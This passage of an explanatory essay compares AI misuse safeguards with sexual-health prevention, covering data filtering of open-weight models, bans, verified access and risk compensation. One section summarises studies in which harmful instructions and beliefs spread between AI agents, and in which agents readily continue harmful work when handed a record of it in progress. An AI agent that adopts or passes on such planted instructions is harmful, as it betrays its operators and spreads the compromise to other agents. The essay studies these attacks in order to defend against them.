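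The agency also said that the attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Uptake among targets is therefore worth counting separately from uptake among providers.

### Building protection into open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can remove its classifier and refusal training. Filtering the training data is a more promising safeguard, because users then have to add knowledge the model never had.

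O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several fairly small models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (units of text, each roughly a short word) about biological threats. Earlier methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request, so filtering offers less protection against a user who can find the right documents.

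The Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, so anyone who wanted a hacking tool could get a much more capable one after the release.

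Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biological weapons because much of hacking is ordinary programming. A developer that filters out descriptions of attacks must still leave in knowledge of how software works, or it would ruin the model for its main customers. Dangerous and ordinary knowledge also overlap in biology, though some of the most dangerous knowledge there may be easier to separate out.

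Even a perfect filter would protect only the models that developers trained with it. Earlier models would remain available, just as a school vaccination programme leaves older people unvaccinated. Those earlier models would matter less over time if newer ones became much more useful to attackers, but only if every developer of a leading open-weight model used the filter. Any developer that did not would give misusers an up-to-date alternative.

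### Instructions that spread between AI agents

Herd protection becomes possible again when harmful instructions pass from one AI agent to another. An agent may read an instruction in a message or a shared file, follow it and pass it on to the agents it contacts, much as a person with an STI may pass it to their partners.

Researchers published several epidemic models of this process in 2026. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate R0 in the simplest case by multiplying the number of agents an infected agent contacts before it recovers or is isolated by the chance that each of those agents adopts the instruction. This is the same formula as for an STI, with the number of contacts and the length of infection combined into one figure.

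An operator can lower R0 by making agents more resistant or by limiting their contacts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that R0 depends only on the product of susceptibility and number of contacts, so making agents ten times more resistant doesn't lower it if each one also contacts ten times as many others. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model in the paper would pass the epidemic threshold with more than ten agents.

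Measurements of adoption vary widely. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks and recorded whether they took a prohibited action. On normal tasks, agents running on four different models did so 0% to 5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a record of harmful work in progress and told the agent to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. An agent that rarely starts harmful work may therefore continue it readily. But the researchers wrote those records with a modified model instead of waiting for a real failure. They also measured only one of the numbers needed for R0, and not how often agents contact each other, recover or pass an instruction on.

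Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, followed transmission from agent to agent. They used an AI model to refine messages promoting a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI, until the messages spread well. Some messages spread through a chain of ten agents, although the belief often changed along the way. Harmful beliefs spread less easily than harmless ones, and three of the six models tested with the AI supremacy message never adopted it. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune. The researchers consider the risk "real but currently limited".

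Such a warning works like a vaccine, so the coverage formula applies to it. *AgentWorm* (2026) provides some values of R0 to try. Its projection covers 40,000 hypothetical agents, each contacting five others per cycle, with a 40% to 84% chance of passing on an infection at each contact. An infected agent would infect 2.0 to 4.2 others in its first cycle and continue until an operator cleaned it. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that the warning is 95% effective.

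| Infected agents cleaned each cycle | R0 over the whole infection | Share infected in the long run | Share of agents that need the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 to 32 | 95% to 97% | More than 100% |
| 50% | 1.6 to 2.4 | 37% to 58% | 39% to 61% |

In this projection, warning every agent would not quite stop the spread if cleaning were slow, but warning about half of them might if cleaning were fast. Fast cleaning would not be enough by itself either. In the earlier STI example, it likewise took both condoms and quicker treatment to bring R0 below 1.

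These results depend on assumptions that may not hold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the usual threshold is calculated as if infected agents of the same type act independently, in a stable environment with plenty of agents left to infect. Real agents may share computer services and passwords, and defenders will change the system once they notice an outbreak. A warning that fails on one agent may also fail on every other agent running the same model.

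In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 53% of the 318 infected agents infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Thailand's programme concentrated on brothels because a small part of the population was likewise responsible for much of the spread of HIV. An operator could similarly warn the most connected agents first. This should reduce transmission more than warning the same number at random, if the operator can identify the most connected ones before an outbreak.

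## Working with users, partners and targets

Warnings work less reliably on people than they did on the AI agents in the *Mind Viruses* experiments. STI programmes have counselled patients for decades with mixed results, and have often achieved more by treating the partners who would otherwise pass an infection on. AI providers can likewise warn users, remove them or check who they are, and can help the targets of misuse protect themselves.

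### Two trials of counselling

The best evidence that advice can prevent infections comes from Project RESPECT, which ran at five public clinics in US cities between 1993 and 1996. *Efficacy of risk-reduction counseling to prevent human immunodeficiency virus* (1998) describes how researchers randomly assigned 5,758 heterosexual patients without HIV to four counselling sessions, two sessions, or two short messages like those clinics normally gave. The two-session version took about 40 minutes in total. According to *Development of risk reduction behavioral counseling for Ebola virus disease survivors*, which adapted this version for another disease, counsellors asked patients to describe their own risks, corrected misunderstandings and helped them choose a small, realistic step to lower their risk.

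Project AWARE tested similar counselling in 2010 with 5,012 patients at nine US clinics. The trial gave every patient a rapid HIV test and randomly assigned them to receive either counselling or only information with it (*Effect of risk-reduction counseling with rapid HIV testing*).

| Trial | What patients received | Patients with a new STI within six months |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | Four counselling sessions | 7.2% |
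| RESPECT | Two counselling sessions | 7.3% |
| RESPECT | Standard messages | 10.4% |
| AWARE | HIV test with counselling | 12.3% |
| AWARE | HIV test with information only | 11.1% |

In RESPECT, counselling prevented an infection in about one patient in 32, and doubling the number of sessions brought no further benefit. The reduction was about 30% over six months but 20% over the full year, so the benefit probably faded. In AWARE, the counselled group had slightly more infections, although the difference could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 6% fewer infections to 33% more, which rules out a benefit as large as the one in RESPECT.

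Haukoos and Thrun's *Eliminating Prevention Counseling to Improve HIV Screening* describes several differences between the trials. AWARE included men who have sex with men, and among these men, those who received counselling had notably more infections than those who did not. AWARE also gave test results during the visit, and a quick negative result may itself change behaviour. Neither difference clearly explains why the benefit disappeared. In earlier trials, slightly more than half of the more intensive programmes reduced infections, while pamphlets, mailings and information sessions did not.

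Haukoos and Thrun conclude that clinics should stop attaching counselling to routine HIV tests, because it takes staff time and discourages clinicians from offering the test. The CDC disagrees in part. Its *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* acknowledge that AWARE did not replicate RESPECT's results but still recommend counselling for sexually active adolescents and for adults at higher risk.

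Counselling both partners may work better, since both have to agree to use a condom. El-Bassel, Gilbert and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of a Couple-Based HIV and Sexually Transmitted Infection Prevention Intervention*, studied 230 couples in which the man was on probation or in a similar programme. Couples assigned to five sessions reported less unprotected sex than those assigned to one session of counselling, testing and referral. But these are self-reports, which proved unreliable in the VOICE trial.

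### Warning a user who intends harm

Patients in RESPECT and AWARE had gone to a clinic about their sexual health, so most of them presumably wanted to avoid infection. Even so, counselling did not reliably help them. A provider that relies on its usage policy to prevent a cyberattack has a harder task, because the person planning the attack already knows it is harmful and wants to carry it out. A policy that users accept without reading is also more like a pamphlet than a conversation about their own plans.

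Warnings can still deter people who fear getting caught. Britain's National Crime Agency tried this with users of "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee. From late 2017 it bought search advertisements telling people who looked for these services that using them was illegal. Ben Collier and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on American ones continued to rise. The comparison was not randomised, and many customers are young people who may not have realised they were committing a crime.

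An AI provider could show a similar message when its classifier blocks a request. This might put off a curious teenager or an employee who is cutting corners, but probably not a professional criminal who expects to remain anonymous. The usage policy is more useful against the criminal because it gives the provider clear grounds to close his account.

### Treating the partner as well as the patient

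If a clinic treats only one partner, the other can pass the infection back. Health departments therefore employ specialists who interview patients, contact their partners and help them get tested and treated. *Disease Intervention Specialist-Delivered Interventions and Other Partner Services for HIV* (Martin, Myderrizi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 American studies of this work. Most found benefits, but the reviewers rated the evidence as strong in only one study and weak in 18. Some studies compared people who accepted help with people who refused it, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

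Contacting partners in person worked better than telephoning them. In one small study, specialists notified fewer of the partners whom patients knew only by a pseudonym and an email address, and fewer of those partners got tested. An AI provider often knows little more about a user than a pseudonym and an email address.

Clinics can also give patients medicine to pass on to their partners, who then do not need an appointment. *Effect of expedited treatment of sex partners on recurrent or persistent gonorrhea* (2005) reports a randomised trial of this approach, in which staff could also deliver the medicine themselves. Between 3 and 19 weeks after treatment, 10% of patients in the expedited group had an infection, compared with 13% of those advised to refer their partners. Most of the benefit was against gonorrhoea (3% compared with 11%). The difference for chlamydia (11% compared with 13%)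 could be due to chance.

A trial in Peru shows that this approach can miss most partners. Clark, Oldenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Partner Therapy Following Gonorrhea/Chlamydia Infection Among Sexual Minority Men in Peru*, gave some men treatment packets for five recent partners and offered others standard counselling. The men with packets were more likely to tell at least one partner about the infection (82.2% against 66.7%), but they told only 8.7% of all their partners, against 8.2% in the other group. Infection still recurred less often among the men with packets (19.8% against 24.0% over a year). One likely reason is that regular partners are easier to tell, and reinfection depends mostly on the partners a man sees again, whereas the spread of infection through the community depends on all his partners.

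Effects on a whole community are harder to demonstrate. *Uptake and Population-Level Impact of Expedited Partner Therapy (EPT)* (Golden, Kerani and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial that introduced free treatment packs across 23 local health areas in Washington State, in random order. The share of patients who received medicine for a partner from their clinician rose from 18% to 34%. Chlamydia and gonorrhoea among women each fell by about 10% more than the general trend would predict, but neither result was statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 30% fall in chlamydia, which was ambitious given that about two-thirds of patients still received no medicine for their partners.

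### When treating the partner makes a large difference

Bacterial vaginosis, an imbalance of vaginal bacteria that affects about a third of women of reproductive age, often returns after treatment. *Male-Partner Treatment to Prevent Recurrence of Bacterial Vaginosis* (2025) describes StepUp, an Australian trial that tested whether male partners contributed to recurrence. It enrolled 164 monogamous couples in which the woman had the condition. All the women received standard treatment. Half of the men took antibiotic tablets and applied an antibiotic cream for a week, while the others were not treated.

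Within 12 weeks, the condition had returned in 35% of women whose partners were treated and 63% of those whose partners were not. The difference was so large that the monitoring board stopped the trial early. Treating about four men prevented one recurrence. Women who kept relapsing may have blamed themselves or the antibiotic when an untreated partner was reinfecting them.

*Management of Recurrent Vaginitis* (Powell, Sobel and Muzny, 2026) describes the trial's limits. The trial included few Black women and did not specifically study women with three or more episodes a year, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts beyond 12 weeks. Men who took more of their medicine protected their partners better, and men outside a trial may take less. Even so, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists now suggests that doctors consider treating male partners. Participants accepted partner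 treatment more easily when staff presented the condition as a shared responsibility.

The strongest evidence for treating the source comes from HIV. Medicine can reduce the amount of virus in a person's body until they no longer transmit it, though it does not cure them. *Antiretroviral Therapy for the Prevention of HIV-1 Transmission* (Fleming, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) reports the final results of HPTN 052, a trial of 1,763 couples in which one partner had HIV. Half of the infected partners started treatment immediately. The others waited until their immune systems had weakened, although all were offered treatment once the early results were known.

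The researchers compared the genes of the viruses to find out whether each new infection had come from the partner in the study. Three people in the early-treatment group caught HIV from their partner, compared with 43 in the delayed group, a 93% reduction in risk. Nobody caught it from a partner whose treatment was stably suppressing the virus. But treating the partner did not protect people against other sources of infection, and another 14 people in the early group and 12 in the delayed group caught HIV from someone else. Among all the infections the researchers could trace, the totals were 17 and 55, a reduction of about 69%.

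*Additional Evidence of the Effectiveness of HIV Treatment as Prevention* (2019) summarises PARTNER2, a study that followed 782 gay couples in Europe. In each couple, one partner had HIV and was taking treatment, and regular blood tests confirmed that it was working. The couples reported more than 76,000 acts of sex without a condom, and nobody caught HIV from his partner. The researchers would have expected about 472 infections without treatment. With none in almost 1,600 couple-years, the true transmission rate is unlikely to be above about 0.2 per 100 couple-years. The couples in the Cochrane review who always used condoms had a rate of 1.14, though they were a different population.

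The blood tests matter because a prescription does not guarantee that the virus is suppressed. A Ugandan study, *Lack of Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy in Preventing HIV Infection*, found no association between treatment and a lower risk of transmission. Most of the people on treatment had started more than two years before joining the study, without the monitoring available in HPTN 052. Partners who transmitted HIV had more virus in their blood than those who did not. The medicine probably prevented transmission where it suppressed the virus, but the couples could not tell whether the virus was suppressed.

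### Banning a user is not a cure

Treating an infectious partner and banning a malicious user both shorten the time in which one person can cause harm. The main difference is that a banned user still wants to carry out the attack and can return under another name, while an infected partner usually wants treatment and has no reason to undo it.

Suppose a user always comes back after a ban. The share of time for which he has access is:

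time to detect him / (time to detect him + time he needs to return)

If the provider takes ten days to detect a misuser and he needs one day to open a new account after each ban, he has access 91% of the time. Cutting detection to one day reduces this to 50%. If stricter identity checks also make him wait nine days for a new account, it falls to 10%. Bans therefore limit access much more when the provider both speeds up detection and makes it harder to return than when it only speeds up detection.

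Recognising such a user is difficult. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) discusses companies that send a model huge numbers of requests to train a competing model on its answers. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million such exchanges to the Chinese company Moonshot and said that the companies involved had hidden where their requests came from. Three million is a lot for one customer but small compared with the 2 billion requests a day that OpenAI was reportedly handling in 2025. An attacker who needs only a few hundred answers would be even harder to find.

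Providers can also warn other people, much as health departments notify partners. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Over ten days, the company closed the accounts it found, told affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Those warnings could protect a target even if the attackers opened new accounts or switched to another AI model, because an organisation that learns which system an intruder has entered can shut the intruder out.

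OpenAI and Anthropic publish regular reports on misuse they have detected, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats. Sharing should reduce the time a banned user can spend at the next provider, but it doesn't stop him from running open-weight models himself. It can also harm honest people, such as a security researcher who loses access everywhere because one company mistook her for a criminal and passed on her name. Health departments generally avoid naming the patient when they notify a partner. AI companies could follow a similar rule by sharing technical signs of an attack and leaving each provider to investigate its own accounts.

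Threat reports cover only the misuse that a provider noticed. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or the same people returning more often. To tell these apart, a provider would have to estimate how many banned users come back and how long each stays active before being detected.

### Checking who the user is

AI developers can verify good users and relax some safeguards for them, as an alternative to removing bad users. This is useful when the same request can be helpful or dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Malicious users can disguise their work as ordinary research of this kind.

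Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 for this reason. It first gave selected cyber defenders and critical infrastructure providers access to the model Claude Mythos Preview, then upgraded them to Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic chooses new members in consultation with the US government and has said it plans a broader programme to which cybersecurity organisations can apply. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, which the technology firm IntuitionLabs describes as invitation-only, does something similar for biology. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, admits a wider range of people.

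| Programme | Who can take part | Which safeguards are relaxed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Those on cybersecurity | Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals, by invitation | Some of those on biology | The same 30-day rule for Mythos-class models |
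| Trusted Access for Cyber, at launch | Individuals who verify their identity, and teams whose employer applies; the most permissive models by invitation | Some of those on cybersecurity | Automated monitoring, and rules against malware, data theft and unauthorised testing |

When Anthropic announced its plans for biologists, it said they would get a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still in place. This limits the damage if the company gives the wrong person access, because a corrupt biologist would not also gain a hacking tool.

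PARTNER2 is a useful comparison because it also involved people who went without a barrier after passing a check. Couples could safely stop using condoms while blood tests showed that HIV remained suppressed. The tests measured what determined the risk of transmission, and staff repeated them. An identity check is done once and establishes who a user is and perhaps where she works. It doesn't establish what she intends, and her intentions or her control of the account may change afterwards. Monitoring after admission is the closest equivalent to repeating the blood test.

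Anthropic can monitor the 30-day record, but a verified defender's normal work may look very like an attack, so a reviewer could struggle to tell the two apart from the record alone. A provider could ask each organisation to register the systems it has permission to test, then investigate any activity aimed elsewhere. This would make a stolen account easier to spot, unless the thief was attacking the organisation that owned the account.

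If strict admission rules let in only large organisations, a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers to find and repair flaws for it. That may work well for widely used software, where one repair can reach thousands of customers, but it does not help with a system that the hospital configured badly itself. OpenAI's broader approach should reach more such defenders, but checking thousands of individuals thoroughly is harder than checking a few dozen companies.

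### Protecting the target

Software repairs protect a target without any check on who uses the AI model, but Project Glasswing combines them with verified access. It gives verified defenders the stronger model so they can find flaws before attackers with similar models do. Anthropic says its partners have already used such models to help secure critically important software. Counting the flaws found can greatly exaggerate the benefit, though, because many may go unrepaired.

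Checking orders for synthetic DNA is one comparable defence against biological weapons. Many of the companies that make DNA to order for laboratories compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is legitimate. These checks make it harder for someone who has information from an AI model to get the material needed to use that information. They work whichever model gave the advice, including an open-weight model with no safeguards.

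Screening of DNA orders, like safeguards on AI models, depends on how many suppliers adopt it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders, have estimated that they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. If a malicious buyer can choose among suppliers, the other 20% matters more. Buyers could also bypass these companies by making DNA on machines in their own laboratories. A legal duty to screen would help if it covered every supplier and machine maker, just as Thailand's condom rule had to cover every brothel because customers could otherwise go elsewhere.

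The lists also need updating. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers tested the software on digital sequences and did not make the proteins.

### Model safeguards or resilience

People disagree about where providers, governments and targets should concentrate their limited money and staff. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model often lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. For example, a marketer and a fraudster may ask for the same persuasive email. The harm depends on who receives the email and what the link in it does, which an email filter can check but the model cannot. They argued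 in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage even when an attacker has a capable model.

Rescorla, a computer security specialist, reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that safeguards are "modestly effective" on models that stay on the provider's computers. But he writes that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users", mainly because they can turn to open-weight models. He argues that safeguards on the leading models at best force well-funded attackers to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results. He would therefore focus on the effects of misuse.

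Anthropic says that preventing every universal bypass of its safeguards is probably impossible, and that it aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough that it can detect them before attackers use them at scale. Its decision to give Mythos Preview to defenders two months before releasing Fable 5 to the public follows the same reasoning, that safeguards give defenders time to become more resilient.

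How long the safeguards delay attacks depends largely on open-weight models. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically trailed the best American models by around six months to a year, though some recent models are closer on certain tasks. In an invented example, defenders who repair 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month have 28% left after a year. If they repair only 2% a month, 78% remain, and the safeguards have mostly postponed the attacks.

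Rescorla's own assessment of cybersecurity gives the developers some support, because he thinks attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. If so, resilience is the right long-term goal, but it is weakest while attackers are gaining new tools, which makes delaying them more valuable. His argument is also about sophisticated users. Model safeguards may still stop many people who lack the skill to run an open-weight model or find a bypass, just as partner treatment in Peru prevented some reinfections even though it missed most partners.

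The case for resilience is strongest against cyberattacks, because defenders can repair many flaws within months. Biological defences take longer, and a new vaccine or a worldwide rule on DNA screening could easily need more than a year. The delay from model safeguards may end before these defences are ready. But a biological attack could also do far more harm, and delaying when an unskilled person can attempt one is useful even if the defences are not ready in time.

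A planner can judge whether the time before open-weight models catch up is being used well by counting the serious flaws that targets have fixed and the DNA suppliers that have started screening. The number of blocked requests does not measure this, because a provider could block millions of them while every hospital remained as vulnerable as before.

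## Checking whether protection leads people to take more risk

A hospital that trusts AI companies to stop attackers may put off repairing its own software. STI researchers have studied a similar concern, called risk compensation, for decades. It means that people take more risks because they feel, or are, better protected. For instance, a man who starts taking PrEP may stop using condoms. This reduces the benefit of PrEP, and a large enough change in behaviour could leave people worse off than before.

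### How much extra risk cancels the benefit

Suppose a share c of a population uses a barrier with efficacy e. If nobody changes their behaviour, the barrier prevents a share ce of the harm, and 1 − ce remains. If everyone's exposure then rises by some factor, the remaining harm rises by the same factor. The benefit is gone when exposure has risen by:

break-even factor = 1 / (1 − ce)

If half the population uses a barrier that is 80% efficacious, exposure can rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.67, before the benefit disappears. That factor rises to 5 if everyone uses the barrier.

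The amount of extra risk that cancels the barrier's benefit depends on who takes it. The barrier stops 80% of the harm its users meet, so if half of people have it and only they change their behaviour, their exposure can rise to five times its original level before the benefit is lost. If only the people without it change, an 80% rise in their exposure is enough to cancel the benefit.

Blower and McLean made an early version of this argument in 1994 about possible HIV vaccines in San Francisco. They concluded that vaccines were unlikely to eradicate HIV there unless people also took considerably fewer risks, and that a vaccination campaign could make the epidemic worse if it led people to take more. Control can also fail long before the break-even point. With an R0 of 1.5, the barrier in the example cuts the number of people each case infects to 0.9, so the infection declines. A 20% rise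 in contacts raises that number to about 1.1, and the infection spreads again.

### PrEP and condom use

PrEP is a likely place to find risk compensation, because it protects against the infection that many men use condoms to avoid. The evidence is mixed. *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Holt, Lea and colleagues, 2018) analysed yearly surveys of gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney from 2013 to 2017, when PrEP use was growing quickly. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* (Ayerdi Aguirrebengoa, Vera García and colleagues, 2021) followed 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic for two years. *Increased condom use among key populations using oral PrEP in Kenya* (Manguro, Musau and colleagues, 2022) followed people through their first three months on PrEP, using records from 80 health facilities.

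| Group | Measure of condom use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and Sydney: all men with casual partners | Always, with those partners | 46% | 31% |
| Melbourne and Sydney: only men without known HIV who were not on PrEP | Always, with those partners | 49% | 40% |
| Madrid: PrEP users | More than half the time | 85% | 30% |
| Kenya: female sex workers on PrEP | Always, in the past month | 69% | 87% |
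| Kenya: men on PrEP who have sex with men | Always, in the past month | 65% | 91% |

The fall in condom use among Australian men who were not on PrEP is the most worrying result, because even a small increase in risk among unprotected people can cancel a benefit. These men may have assumed that their partners were taking PrEP or that HIV had become rarer. The surveys questioned different men each year, as aidsmap's *Rapid change in Australian gay men's safer sex practices* notes, so they cannot show how any one man's behaviour changed. Condom use had already been falling for more than 15 years, but it fell unusually fast between 2016 and 2017, when PrEP use among HIV-negative men rose from 7% to 24%. Even so, about 70% of men with casual partners continued to avoid any serious risk of HIV, because PrEP made up for the fall in condom use.

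The Madrid study had no comparison group and included only people who stayed for the full two years. The Kenyan figures cover an even more select group, since only 22% of the sex workers and 17% of the men stayed for three months. At their first visit, 65% of the men who stayed had reported always using condoms, compared with 77% of the men who left. But people determined to avoid HIV may be more likely both to keep taking PrEP and to start using condoms. Staff also gave patients condoms and counselling, then asked whether they were using condoms, so some patients may have given the answer they thought staff wanted.

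A randomised trial in Senegal gives some support to the Kenyan result. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, randomly assigned 500 women in Dakar to be offered PrEP either immediately or later. The analysis included 308 of them. By then, 46% of the first group and 11% of the second were using PrEP. Women in the first group were 11 percentage points more likely to report using a condom with all of their last three clients, although the confidence interval runs from 1 to 21 points. For the last client alone, the difference was 3 points and could be due to chance.

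These were self-reports too. The researchers also asked indirectly, by having each woman say how many statements on a list were true but not which ones. Measured this way, condom use in the comparison group was about 15 percentage points lower than when women were asked directly.

People who joined a PrEP programme in Kenya or Senegal also met staff who encouraged condom use, which may explain why condom use did not fall. The women in Dakar also did not fully trust the tablets. Only 38% of PrEP users thought they would be very unlikely to catch HIV from an infected partner if they used PrEP alone, while 91% thought so if they also used a condom. Toh and colleagues warn that condom use could fall if confidence in PrEP grows.

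### One user's risk and everyone's risk

A PrEP user who gives up condoms raises his own risk, but the effect on the population is harder to predict. *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation* (Jenness, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) examined both with a computer model of HIV spreading among American men who have sex with men. Men in the model qualified for PrEP if they had recently had risky sex, and up to 40% of those who qualified could take it at any one time. About a fifth of users never took their tablets. The researchers then simulated what would happen if different groups of users stopped using condoms altogether.

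| Who stops using condoms | HIV infections per 1,000 exposures among PrEP users | HIV infections per 100 person-years in the population | Share of infections that PrEP prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.64 | 2.08 | 33% |
| Users who take at least two tablets a week | 0.69 | 2.04 | 34% |
| All users, including those who take no tablets | 1.05 | 2.39 | 25% |

When only the men who took their tablets fairly regularly gave up condoms, their own risk rose by 8%, but infections in the population fell by 2%. Infections fell because more of these men's partners, who were now having sex without condoms, qualified for PrEP. The share of time that uninfected men spent on PrEP rose from 25% to 29%, and the extra protection slightly outweighed the extra exposure.

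The 2% fall is much smaller than the variation between runs of the model. It also depends on newly eligible men being able to get PrEP, and those on a clinic's waiting list would be unprotected. The worst-case result is more useful, because PrEP still prevented a quarter of infections when every user gave up condoms. But the model assumed that PrEP users decided whether a couple used a condom, so it left out men not on PrEP who stopped using condoms with each other because PrEP had become common. Some of the Australian men may have done this.

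### Falling HIV and rising STIs

Jenness and colleagues modelled only HIV. PrEP has no efficacy against gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis, so the break-even factor for those infections is 1 / (1 − 0), or 1. Any rise in exposure therefore leads to more of these infections, unless something else about the PrEP programme offsets it.

HIV infections can therefore fall while other STIs rise. Nobody in the Madrid study caught HIV, but the participants had 197 other STIs per 100 person-years. In Australia, new HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men fell by 16% in Victoria and 11% in New South Wales between 2016 and 2017. Diagnoses of other STIs increased over the same period, which Holt and colleagues attribute partly to PrEP users being tested every three months.

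The rise in other STIs has causes besides PrEP. *Emerging and re-emerging STIs* (Walsh, Fountain and Sinka, 2026) reports that syphilis has become endemic among these men in England, but its return began in 2003, years before PrEP was available.

Von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Questioning risk compensation*, doubt that PrEP causes people to take more risk. They followed 1,326 PrEP users in and around Copenhagen. The rate of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis rose from 35.3 per 100 person-years before PrEP to 81.2 during use. The number of tests also roughly tripled, and when the researchers adjusted for testing and age, the increase was 35%. Infections had begun to rise 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP. The researchers conclude that people seek PrEP when they are already taking more risks.

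The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people in Denmark qualified for PrEP by having had a recent STI. That alone would produce a rise in infections before PrEP. When the researchers left out the six months before PrEP, the adjusted increase was 91% instead of 35%, and they think the true figure lies between the two. They also define risk compensation unusually strictly, as riskier behaviour that cancels the whole benefit of protection. A smaller increase in risky behaviour would not meet that definition but could still spread infections.

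Studies that test everyone equally often, or assign PrEP at random, avoid some of these problems. *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* found no increase in either infection among Los Angeles men who were tested every six months whether or not they were on PrEP, although they had sex without condoms with about 2.5 more partners per six months while taking it. In PROUD, a British trial that randomly assigned men to start PrEP immediately or later, more of those who started immediately reported sex without condoms by one measure (21% compared with 12%), but the two groups had similar rates of other STIs.

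PrEP therefore probably leads some men to use condoms less often, though simple before-and-after comparisons exaggerate the effect on other STIs. Regular testing may offset some of the extra exposure by finding infections earlier.

### Sexual behaviour after HPV vaccination

*HPV vaccination has not increased sexual activity or accelerated sexual debut* (Brouwer, Delinger and colleagues, 2019) reports that some parents decline the HPV vaccine because they fear it will encourage their children to have sex. There is little support for this fear in the evidence. Cochrane's *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* (Henschke, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) found six studies of about 470,000 girls and women that used other STIs as a measure of sexual activity. None found an association between vaccination and these infections, and the reviewers rated the evidence as moderately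 certain.

McGill Reporter's *HPV vaccine does not appear to increase risky sexual behaviour in teen girls* describes the largest of these studies, which followed 260,493 girls in Ontario. About half were eligible for the province's school vaccination programme. The researchers compared girls who reached the eligible school year just before and just after the programme began. Eligibility depended on age, not on a family's attitude to vaccination, so the two groups should have been similar in other ways.

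HealthDay's *HPV vaccination does not seem to promote unsafe sex in teens* (2015) reports that at the end of an American study, vaccinated girls had 6.8 STIs per 1,000, compared with 4.2 among unvaccinated girls. Comparing only these final rates could mislead, because rates had risen by nearly the same amount in both groups. The vaccinated girls had probably been at higher risk from the start.

*Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* found a less reassuring result. Vaccinated girls were less likely to use condoms with a steady partner, although they had slightly fewer partners overall. They were also more likely to use contraceptives, so some may have replaced condoms with the pill.

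The vaccine may affect behaviour less than PrEP because girls usually receive it years before they start having sex, and it protects against an infection that few teenagers think about when deciding whether to do so. It also leaves the risks of pregnancy and HIV unchanged. PrEP users, in contrast, choose protection against a danger they are already thinking about. If this explanation is right, risk compensation is most likely when people know about a barrier and it removes their main reason for caution.

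### AI releases that depend on safeguards

An AI provider knows which safeguards it has, and the danger of misuse can be its main reason for holding a model back. Better safeguards may therefore lead it to release a more capable model or give more people access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* gives an example. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its first Mythos-class model to a small number of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for wider release. Less than three months later, it judged its safeguards good enough and released Fable 5 to the public. The company had said from the start that wider access would depend on safeguards, so the causal link between better safeguards and wider access is clearer than the link between protection and risk-taking in most of the PrEP studies.

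This fits the definition of risk compensation, but it was not necessarily a mistake. The couples in PARTNER2 could safely go without condoms because HIV treatment was working. The question is whether the safeguards are good enough for the additional exposure, and the break-even sum can be rearranged to answer it. If a release multiplies the number of attempts at misuse by k, and the safeguards apply to every attempt, harm stays level only if they stop at least this share:

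efficacy needed = 1 − 1/k

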